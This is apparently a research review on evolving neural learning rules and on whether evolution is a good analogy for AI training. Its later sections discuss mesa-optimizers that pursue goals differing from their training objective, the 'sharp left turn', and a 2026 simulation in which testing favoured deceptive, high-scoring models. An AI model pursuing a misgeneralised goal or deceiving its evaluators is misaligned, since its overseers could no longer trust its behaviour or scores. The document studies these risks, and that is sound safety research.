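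Godzik and colleagues then replaced the inherited teaching signal with prediction. A second network predicted the robot's next sensor readings, and its errors changed the weights of both networks. In eight of 11 evolutionary runs, the best robot never crashed in 1,000 epochs, nor did it crash when run for up to 50,000. The best robots from the other three runs began to hit dark walls after 700 to 800 epochs. Godzik and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that the next sensor reading can correct a prediction however long the robot lives, while the environment never corrects an inherited teaching signal.

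The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the predicting robots also had larger networks with hidden layers. Their weights changed slowly, and at first they showed no sign of adapting to the colour of the walls, so some of their stability may have come from learning less. After 100 epochs with white walls, some crashed as soon as the walls turned dark. They recovered after more time in the dark-walled environment, whereas the self-teaching robots kept crashing.

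## What happens when the learning rule itself is selected?

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter supplied the learning rule, the formula that turns experience into changes in a learner's weights. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) evolved this rule instead. Each network started with random weights, so it inherited only a rule for changing them.

### A genotype for a learning rule

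Chalmers's networks have two to seven inputs, plus one that is always on, all connected directly to a single output. A task is a list of input patterns with a correct output, 0 or 1, for each. After every pattern, the program changes each weight by an amount that depends on four numbers: the activity of the input (a), the network's output (o), the correct output (t) and the current weight (w). The formula combines these numbers and their pairwise products:

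Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

The genotype has 35 bits. Five set the overall scale, k₀, and each of the other ten coefficients has its own three bits, which set it to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. Every connection uses the same formula.

One rule that fits this formula is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

Δw = ηa(t − o)

Here η is the step size. The rule raises the weights from active inputs when the output is too low and lowers them when it is too high. A genotype with k₀ = 4, k₈ = −2, k₉ = 2 and zeros elsewhere encodes the delta rule with a step size of 8. If an input is fully active and the output is 0.7 when it should be 1, that input's weight rises by 8 × 1 × 0.3, or 2.4.

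The program scored each rule on 20 tasks. For each task, it created a network with random weights, trained it with the rule for ten passes through the patterns, and measured its average error. Fitness was 100% minus that error, averaged over the tasks, so a rule that produced no learning scored about 50%. The population had 40 rules and evolved for 1,000 generations.

No rule in the first generation scored above 60%. In ten runs, the best final rules scored between 79.2% and 98.3%, with an average of 92.3%. Two of the ten were the delta rule, and two more were close variants, such as 8(a − 0.5)(t − o). Across all runs with similar settings, the delta rule emerged about 20% of the time. About one in 1.5 million possible genotypes encodes it, so a random sample of 40,000, the most a run could test, would include it only about 3% of the time.

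Chalmers acknowledges that he chose the formula knowing it could express a good rule. Evolving backpropagation would require either a much more complex genotype or one designed in advance to produce it.

### Few tasks and many tasks

Chalmers also tested the best rules on ten tasks that had played no part in selection.

| Tasks used in selection | Fitness on those tasks | Fitness on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
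| 1 | 89.7% | 53% |
| About 10 | About 90% | Almost as high |
| 20 | 92.3% | 91.9% |

Rules selected on a single task did well on that task but were nearly useless on others. One of Chalmers's tasks shows how this can happen. The network has to recognise one particular pattern out of twelve, so the correct output is 0 for the other eleven. The rule Δw = −a lowers the weight of every active input, whatever the correct output is, until the network always outputs 0, which gives it a fitness of 92%. On another task, where the correct output is 1 for eight of the twelve patterns, the same rule would score 33%.

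A learning rule that evolves on one task can have the answer built in and ignore the training signal. A 35-bit genotype has room for an answer like "always 0", but it is too short to list the 96 correct outputs for just eight of Chalmers's tasks. A short rule can do well on many tasks only by taking the answers from the training signal, so it will probably also work on tasks it did not evolve on. Chalmers regards the rules that evolved on one task as a way for an inborn ability to develop, rather than as learning.

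*Nurturing as Safe Exploration Promotes the Evolution of Generalized Supervised Learning* (Hoke, 2017) repeated the experiment with 30 runs for each number of tasks from 1 to 20. Performance on new tasks again rose with the number of tasks used in selection.

The number of tasks needed during selection to produce networks that generalise depends on how the genotype describes the network. In Tonelli and Mouret's *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (2013), networks had to learn from rewards which of four levers to press when each of four lights came on. The experimenters selected networks using only a few of the 256 possible ways to assign a lever to each light, then tested the best networks on all 256. Networks whose genotype listed every connection separately needed at least six assignments during selection to generalise as well as networks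 with a more compact genotype did after two.

The compact genotype described neurons in groups and treated all neurons in a group alike. If selection favoured a connection that let one light's response change, the other lights got the same connection, even if no assignment used in selection had required it. With the separate listing, selection had to find each of these connections individually.

Adding tasks also helps only if they differ in the right respects. *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks* describes a search for learning rules, written as short mathematical expressions, for networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. The search rediscovered efficient rules based on gradient descent. According to the paper, however, evolved rules can also exploit regularities that the experimenter overlooked. In one task, a neuron had to detect a repeated pattern in the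 timing of its inputs. If the inputs that carried the pattern had also fired at a different average rate from the others, selection could have favoured a rule that responded to the rate and ignored the timing, and adding more tasks with the same flaw would not have exposed it.

### A separate rule for every connection

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved learning rules for much larger networks and gave each connection its own rule. The rules are Hebbian, like the one in the chess experiment, and take this form:

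Δw = η(A × oᵢoⱼ + B × oᵢ + C × oⱼ + D)

Here oᵢ is the activity of the sending neuron and oⱼ is the activity of the receiving neuron. Each connection inherits its own values of η, A, B, C and D.

Suppose that η = 0.1, A = 0.5, B = −0.2, C = 0.4 and D = 0.1, and that the connection starts with a random weight of 0.05. If oᵢ is 0.8 and oⱼ is −0.5, the four terms are −0.20, −0.16, −0.20 and 0.10. They add up to −0.46, so the weight falls by 0.046 in one step, to 0.004. If the receiving neuron's activity had been 0.5, the weight would have risen by 0.034. The formula doesn't use a correct answer or a reward; only the outer loop uses the reward, when it scores the whole lifetime.

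In one experiment, the network controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and fitness was the distance it walked in 1,000 time steps. The outer loop was an evolution strategy. It kept one set of coefficients, tested 500 randomly altered copies each generation and moved the set towards the alterations that scored well. Selection used both an intact robot and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi compared the evolved rules with a network whose evolved weights stayed fixed during life.

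| Robot | Used in selection | Distance with fixed weights | Distance with evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,604 | 1,051 |
| Damaged right front leg | Yes | 1,431 | 1,019 |
| Damaged left front leg | No | 68 | 452 |

The networks with evolved rules started every lifetime from new random weights and reached good weights within 30 to 80 time steps. They made the robots used in selection walk less far than the fixed networks did, but made the new robot walk much further. However, these are the best results from a single evolutionary run, and performance on the new robot varied widely. In a second experiment, driving a car on randomly generated tracks, the evolved rules scored 872 and the fixed weights 711.

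Even with random starting weights, selection may not produce a general way of learning. Suppose A, B and C are 0 at two connections, while ηD is 0.05 at one and −0.02 at the other. After 20 steps, the first weight has risen by 1 and the second has fallen by 0.4, whatever the robot has sensed. Najarro and Risi drew the starting weights from between −0.1 and 0.1, so by then the starting values would hardly matter. Rules like these would specify particular weights almost as directly as a list of weights would. They could not adapt to a damaged leg, but a network could combine them with other rules that respond to experience.

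Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, raised this concern about the earlier result. They reproduced it, then widened selection to four versions of the robot and tested on a fifth with longer front legs. The fifth robot walked 364 units with the evolved rules and 202 with fixed weights. This gap was smaller than before and about the size of the variation between trials. In the car task, fixed networks also drove well under new conditions.

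Palm and colleagues expected networks to generalise better if many connections had to share a few rules. But when the outer loop had to find both the rules and their assignment to connections, the robots barely moved. Sharing made the search much larger even though it reduced the number of rules. With 96 rules, the outer loop had to adjust a preference for each rule at each of 12,288 connections, or about 1.2 million numbers, compared with 61,440 when every connection had its own rule. In parallel work, *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules* (Pedersen and Risi, 2021) started with one rule per connection and merged similar rules during evolution. This produced a more robust agent with far fewer evolved parameters, so sharing can help if the search has a good way to reach it.

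### What a rule can store

A rule that all connections share can't specify individual weights. Two connections with the same weight and activity change in the same way, so any difference between them must come from their starting weights or from experience. If each connection has its own rule, selection can store at least as much in the rules as in the starting weights. The number of inherited values therefore depends on whether connections share a rule. In this table, the weights for Orchard and Wang's networks include the neurons' inherited thresholds.

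| Experiment | Inherited weights | Inherited values for the learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | None | 11, shared by all connections |
| Orchard and Wang (2016), no learning | 125 | None |
| Orchard and Wang, Hebbian rule | 125 | 5, shared |
| Orchard and Wang, rule computed by networks | 85 | 38, shared |
| Najarro and Risi, robot | None | 61,440, five per connection |
| Najarro and Risi, car | None in the layers that learn | 456,640, five per connection |

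Orchard and Wang's *The Evolution of a Generalized Neural Learning Rule* shows how much a learner can gain by inheriting a few shared learning-rule values along with its weights. Simulated animals searched for food, but each had a sensory error that shifted the food's apparent direction by a constant angle throughout its life. Selection acted on each genotype's average performance over 32 lifetimes with different angles. Animals that could not learn specialized in a narrow range of angles and found little food at about half of all the angles. Animals that also inherited five values for a Hebbian rule coped with all the angles after a short period of learning.

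The third type of animal used two small inherited networks to calculate the changes in its weights and thresholds. It found slightly less food than the Hebbian type under the conditions used for selection. Orchard and Wang then extended life from 3,000 to 25,000 actions and changed the angle every 1,000 actions. The Hebbian type stopped finding food after about 13,000 actions, while the third type kept finding it to the end, possibly because the Hebbian formula doesn't include the current weight and so can't make smaller changes when a weight has grown too large. The two types also differed in brain size and in whether learning could change thresholds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

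Information inherited in a learning rule also lasts longer than information inherited in starting weights, because learning overwrites the weights, while the rule stays the same and acts throughout life. When Najarro and Risi set a third of a walking robot's weights to zero, its rules restored a working set within about ten time steps. A network that had inherited only its weights could not have recovered them.

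Selection can also adapt a network's structure to a learning rule that the experimenter has chosen. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* keeps standard Hebbian rules and uses selection to determine which neurons to connect. It suggests that the rule doesn't need to evolve if the connections are suitable. In a 2003 experiment that the paper discusses, Stanley and colleagues found fixed recurrent networks more effective than evolved Hebbian rules. Those rules depended only on the activity of two neurons, while the rules in the newer study multiply that activity by a reward.

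### When is a learning rule worth inheriting?

Chalmers concluded that diverse environments favour learning and constant ones favour inborn behaviour, but his networks always started from random weights, so they could not evolve an inborn solution. A simple model shows what to expect when they can. Suppose a life lasts 100 days, a learner without the right behaviour needs ten days to acquire it, and one behaviour is right in a proportion p of lifetimes. The table gives the share of days on which an individual behaves correctly.

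| Inheritance | p = 1 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual behaviour, no learning | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| A learning rule, random start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The usual behaviour and a learning rule | 100% | 99.5% | 95% |

If an individual already inherits the usual behaviour, a learning rule adds (1 − p)(1 − k/T), where k is the number of days learning takes and T is the lifespan in days. As in Le's model, this gain disappears when the environment never changes (p = 1). It also disappears when learning takes a whole lifetime (k = T), which agrees with Lange and Sprekeler's conclusion about behaviours too complex to learn in time.

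Hoke let starting weights evolve together with Chalmers's learning rule. As the number of tasks rose, performance at birth fell, and the evolved rules became better at learning new tasks from random weights. Selection favoured better performance at birth when Hoke scored networks throughout their training, and better learning rules when he scored them only afterwards. Hoke compares scoring only after training to parents protecting their young from the consequences of mistakes.

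Hoke's result does not show that unpredictability caused the shift. Each genotype had separate starting weights for every task, and the program always used the right set, so a network could have been born with the answers to all 20 tasks. But each five-input task added 18 bits to the genotype, while the learning rule stayed at 35 bits. The inborn answers may have become worse because selection had to get more bits right with the same population and number of generations.

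Changing conditions during a learner's life tests the value of learning more directly. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) examined networks that grow from an inherited developmental program and can then change their connections. In a stable environment, these changes only fine-tuned behaviour that the grown network already had, but they produced real adaptation when conditions changed during the network's life. The most useful learning rules were mostly anti-Hebbian, meaning that they weakened a connection when the neurons at both ends were active together.

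Experiments on living animals suggest that selection also acts on what is easy to learn. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of inborn knowledge in animals, describes work by Dunlap and Stephens, who paired an unpleasant taste with either a colour or a smell over dozens of generations of fruit flies. The reliability of each signal in earlier generations affected what later generations learned.

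## What do these experiments imply for comparisons between AI training and evolution?

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people now use contraception. Some writers on AI safety treat this as a warning that training a system by one standard can make it pursue another. Their critics reply that evolution gives a brain only its starting point, while AI developers adjust the trained system itself. The experiments are relevant to this dispute because their outer loops, like evolution, set only what a learner begins with.

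### The argument from human evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on the developers' objective. If the resulting network also searches, for example by comparing plans, there are two optimizers, and their objectives may differ. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

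In their example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Aiming for doors and aiming for red things earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which goal the agent learns. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

In human evolution, for example, selection produced brains that pursue goals, and people use them to do things that were new to evolution, such as building computers, or that defeat its objective, such as deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

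Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, in passages quoted in Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). They argue that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but that a goal which matched the selection criterion only in past conditions does not. In their view, this is why human abilities carried over from the ancestral environment to Moon landings, while behaviour that served reproduction did not. They expect AI to take a similar "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly become much more general and its earlier good behaviour breaks down. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, bases the comparison on the fact that gradient descent and natural selection both blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour.

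### The reply that evolution sets only a starting point

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to the program that engineers write to train a system. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained system. Evolution corresponds to the engineers' work, or at most to an automatic search for a few of the program's settings. Byrnes points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion connections, so almost everything an adult knows must come from learning. In a later correction to the essay, Byrnes grants that the number of connections is an uncertain guide to how much information a brain stores.

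Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, gives a reason why a starting point might be unable to include certain goals. The genome cannot wire a circuit that responds when a person thinks about death, because the concept of death forms during learning, in a place the genome cannot specify in advance. People who are blind from birth develop a very different layout of brain areas, which suggests that the places where concepts form are not predictable. The genome can wire circuits to the nerve cells of the eye, whose positions are predictable, so an inborn detector for cute faces is possible. Turner infers that the genome specifies fairly simple machinery, from which values develop through learning.

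A commenter on Turner's essay objects that older brain circuits already regulate bodily states such as fear, and that newer areas learn to predict those states. On this account, the thought of an armed stranger can set off the old fear circuits without any gene having to locate the concept of a weapon. The mechanism is plausible, but the commenter's only evidence is this everyday example.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also calculates that if a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. In most animals, this learning is lost at death. Once humans had culture, each generation could keep some of what the last had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, the human sharp left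 turn happened because people began to pass on learning that had previously been lost. AI developers do not run a billion steps of learning for each outer step and then delete the learner, so Pope sees no comparable gain for AI to make by retaining lost learning.

The 2026 essay *The evolution argument sucks* notes that evolution produces a genome, from which brains develop in many different environments. It argues that evolution's failure to give every human one abstract goal is some evidence against specifying an AI's goals through architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) alone, but that nobody is trying to do that.

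Some writers compare gradient descent to evolution rather than to human learning. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, notes that neural networks have separate phases of training and use, which human learning doesn't seem to have, and that pretraining draws on text from the entire internet. The comparison also depends on how much of a mind is inborn. Answering CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes contrasts the view that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm with a school, associated with Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives lifetime learning a smaller role. Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school.

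### Does the difference in mechanism make human evolution irrelevant?

Pope also argues that modern humans don't show what happens when a trained system meets new conditions. They are new learners who grew up with different experiences, not people who were trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern city. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, accepts that this would explain why modern humans behave differently from their ancestors, but he is not reassured. He argues that if a system's goals depend on the details of its learning process and data, developers who keep changing both have little reason to expect the goals to stay the same.

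Mowshowitz adds that human history must count as evidence, because a world in which civilisation had developed gradually and people consciously maximised their descendants would have made everyone less worried. Pope's reply puts the disagreement in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns, and H the fact that humans had one. Then

odds of G after learning H = odds of G before × P(H | G) / P(H | not G)

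Suppose someone gives G a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and P(H | G) is 1. If P(H | not G) is 0.1, observing H raises the odds to 10 to 4, or a probability of 71%. But Pope argues that P(H | not G) is also about 1, because the sudden preservation of learning would have produced the human case anyway. Observing H would then leave the probability at about 20%.

Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes the history behind Pope's second number. Animals pass on acquired information by imitation, through conditions in the womb and by altering their surroundings, as beavers do with dams. If such channels are old and common, their appearance cannot explain a jump that only humans made. Kulveit imagines a world where repeating one 128-bit message gives a 50% advantage in fitness. Animals there might already be able to transmit the message but not have it,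 so progress would be sudden once one of them found it by chance. Since nobody knows whether culture began in a similar way, Kulveit concludes that we cannot use human history to rule out a similar discontinuity in AI.

In a 2025 review, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to offer detailed lessons, but argues for the same worry without relying on evolution. He imagines a designer, Ev, who writes the human learning algorithm and inborn drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. Ev wants humans to leave many descendants, checks the design in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and leaves. Ev returns today to find ice cream, video games and contraception. Because Ev corresponds to a programmer, the objection that engineers do not work like evolution no longer applies. Byrnes grants that programmers could supervise their systems much more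 closely than Ev did, and that this would make a big difference.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, stresses that AI developers, like dog breeders, control both the environment and the behaviour they reward. The essay describes dogs as a fairly reassuring case, but warns that a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with better owners.

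### Which AI practices are Baldwinian?

In his 2021 essay, Byrnes distinguishes between development that restarts a learner from scratch after each change and development that preserves its knowledge. The same distinction divides existing practices as follows.

| Practice | What the outer process sets | What happens to the results of learning | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search with fresh training | Settings such as the learning rate | The program discards them | Baldwinian |
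| Architecture search with fresh training | The network's layout | The program discards them | Baldwinian |
| MAML | Starting weights, by gradient descent | The program discards them | Baldwinian, but without selection |
| Population-based training | Which networks to copy, and their settings | Copies carry the trained weights | Lamarckian for the weights |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Nothing, since one network trains throughout | The network keeps its weights | Neither; closest to one long lifetime |
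| Learning from the text of a conversation | The model's weights, by gradient descent | They are gone in a new conversation, unless the developer saves them | Baldwinian, but without selection |

The first two rows need qualifying. A search that tries settings at random and keeps the best has only one generation, so it involves selection but no inheritance. Some architecture searches also save computation by letting candidates reuse each other's trained weights, which makes them partly Lamarckian.

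Ordinary pretraining supplies the starting weights for fine-tuning, but it does not choose them by how well the network performs after fine-tuning, and the finished model keeps what it learned in both stages. So although the two stages together can look Baldwinian, the most familiar way of making a large language model has no outer loop like the one in the experiments. This favours Byrnes and Pope.

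However, developers may also select starting points by performance after learning. They do this if they train several models, keep the recipe whose finished model does best and use it to train the next model from new random weights. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats AI development similarly, with training data, architectural features and fine-tuning objectives as the genes that models share. In most of its simulations, testing favoured deceptive models that scored highly but had little true value. Only a combination of improving evaluators and adapting the tests raised fitness and true value while reducing deceptive beliefs.

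When a new model trains on text that the previous one wrote or edited, some learning also passes between them outside the weights, as it does between people in human culture. Pope considers this feedback riskier than AI systems doing AI research, because it could move a model away from human-compatible values, but still expects it to be manageable.

The last row of the table concerns learning that leaves the weights unchanged. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat window to test whether the model had retained it. The model can use the explanation within the first conversation, but the second starts from the same weights. Pretraining shaped those weights partly according to how well the model used earlier text to predict later text, much as MAML shapes starting weights according to performance after learning.

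### Can an outer process favour a goal unlike its own?

Pope cites MAML and the study of it by Raghu and colleagues. The other arguments rest mainly on human history and engineering practice. These writers do not apply the rest of the experiments to those arguments, so doing so is an inference.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument requires that training can produce an optimizer and that the optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training. Singh and colleagues' worm-hunting agent supports the second claim, since it ate the most worms when its reward was mainly for novelty. The experiment does not bear on the first claim, because the experimenters built the agent's planning method and used the search only to choose its reward.

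The mismatch also had a different cause from the one in the maze. Reaching red things worked as well as reaching doors during training, whereas rewarding novelty worked much better than rewarding eating, because it made up for the agent's faulty model of the world. An outer process can therefore select a different goal because it measures results accurately.

Ackley and Littman's shielding suggests a third cause. Once their agents approached food from birth, selection no longer kept the inherited evaluations from decaying. This complicates Kulveit's remark that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except humans. If alignment means behaviour that serves reproduction, an animal can be aligned even if its inherited goal has decayed. The decay would matter only when the animal had to learn again.

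*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies a related design to alignment research, in which selection sets the weights of several objectives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current AI systems have acquired preferences rather than inherent values, because natural selection has not shaped them to survive and reproduce. Ackley and Littman's agents did have an inherited goal in a narrower sense, because they inherited an evaluation network that learning could not change. A language model usually has no such protected part, since fine-tuning can change weights set during pretraining.

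### What happens in new conditions?

Pope distinguishes a trained system that receives new inputs from a new learner that trains on new data. The experiments include failures in both cases. Carse and Oreland took starting weights that had evolved with one prediction task and trained them on a reversed version of it, which made the animals worse at finding food. This is an example of Pope's second case, because the same starting point received different training.

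Najarro and Risi's fixed-weight robot is an example of the first. The outer loop set its weights directly, as gradient descent does, and nothing changed them afterwards. The robot walked far with an intact body but hardly at all with an injury it had not met during selection, so setting weights directly does not guarantee good behaviour in new conditions. However, the robot only walked badly, whereas Hubinger and colleagues fear a system that skilfully pursues another goal.

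Godzik and colleagues' self-teaching robots fit neither description, because the same individuals kept learning after the period used to select them. They did well for ten epochs and later crashed into walls. An AI system that keeps learning while in use, which Byrnes considers a very plausible route to general AI, could fail in a similar way. This kind of failure is less relevant to a model whose weights no longer change.

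These results also make the comparison to dog breeding less reassuring. The experimenters were breeders in that essay's sense, since they chose the environment and the score. Godzik and colleagues' robots still crashed, because the score covered only part of the time they ran.

### How much can the outer process specify?

Turner and Byrnes base their arguments on the genome being much smaller than the brain. Most of the neural-network experiments do not limit the genome in this way. Midler and Vazquez's genotype lists every starting weight, and Najarro and Risi's has five values for every connection. These studies cannot show what a small genome is unable to encode.

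The experiments also don't test Turner's point about learned concepts. Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks received sensory signals and the agent's energy directly, the kinds of input Turner thinks a genome can use. An experimenter could test his point by connecting an inherited evaluation network to a layer whose weights start at random, then checking whether selection can still make the network's ratings useful.

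Chalmers's experiment supports Byrnes's doubt that an outer search will design the learning algorithm of a general AI. A run used up to 800,000 short trainings (40,000 rules on 20 tasks each) to choose 35 bits in a formula that Chalmers had picked. If each training took a week, doing 800,000 of them one after another would take about 15,000 years. Outer loops that use gradient descent get more information from each training, so this estimate does not apply to MAML.

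Byrnes also doubts that training can easily produce a system that both starts with a lot of knowledge and learns well, because existing knowledge reduces the benefit of learning. Orchard and Wang's animals did both to a modest degree. They inherited starting weights as well as a learning rule, and the rule remained useful because each lifetime brought a different sensory error. Text is somewhat unpredictable in the same way, since a document may introduce names and facts that earlier training could not supply.

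### What does it cost to discard learning?

Pope calls the deletion of each generation's learning a crippling flaw. In the experiments, its effect depends on the problem. In Benito and colleagues' comparisons, discarding what individuals had learned helped on deceptive blocks and usually in the search for unconnected points, but made almost no difference on maximum cut.

None of these comparisons involves knowledge that builds up over generations, which is central to Pope's account of humans. Le's social learners could copy tendencies from successful members of the previous generation, but their task was to match a single pattern of settings, so they had no growing body of knowledge to add to.

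Pope uses MAML to argue that AI gains little from a large inner loop. According to Pope, MAML used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop than on its outer loop, and Raghu and colleagues got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop learning, or none at all. However, the networks with none skipped it only during testing, after training in which at least the final layer had adapted to each task.

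MAML also uses far fewer learning steps than the billion in Pope's calculation. The animals in the food-finding experiment had tiny networks and learned a single task from 5,000 actions per lifetime. Midler and Vazquez used longer training but selected and taught their networks on the same task, so their experiment could not reveal a conflict between selection and teaching. A closer test of Pope's account would select learners for one outcome, teach them many other tasks, and discard what each generation learned, repeating this for many generations. The experimenter could then let learners teach their successors, and measure how abruptly their abilities rose and whether they still achieved the outcome their ancestors were selected for.
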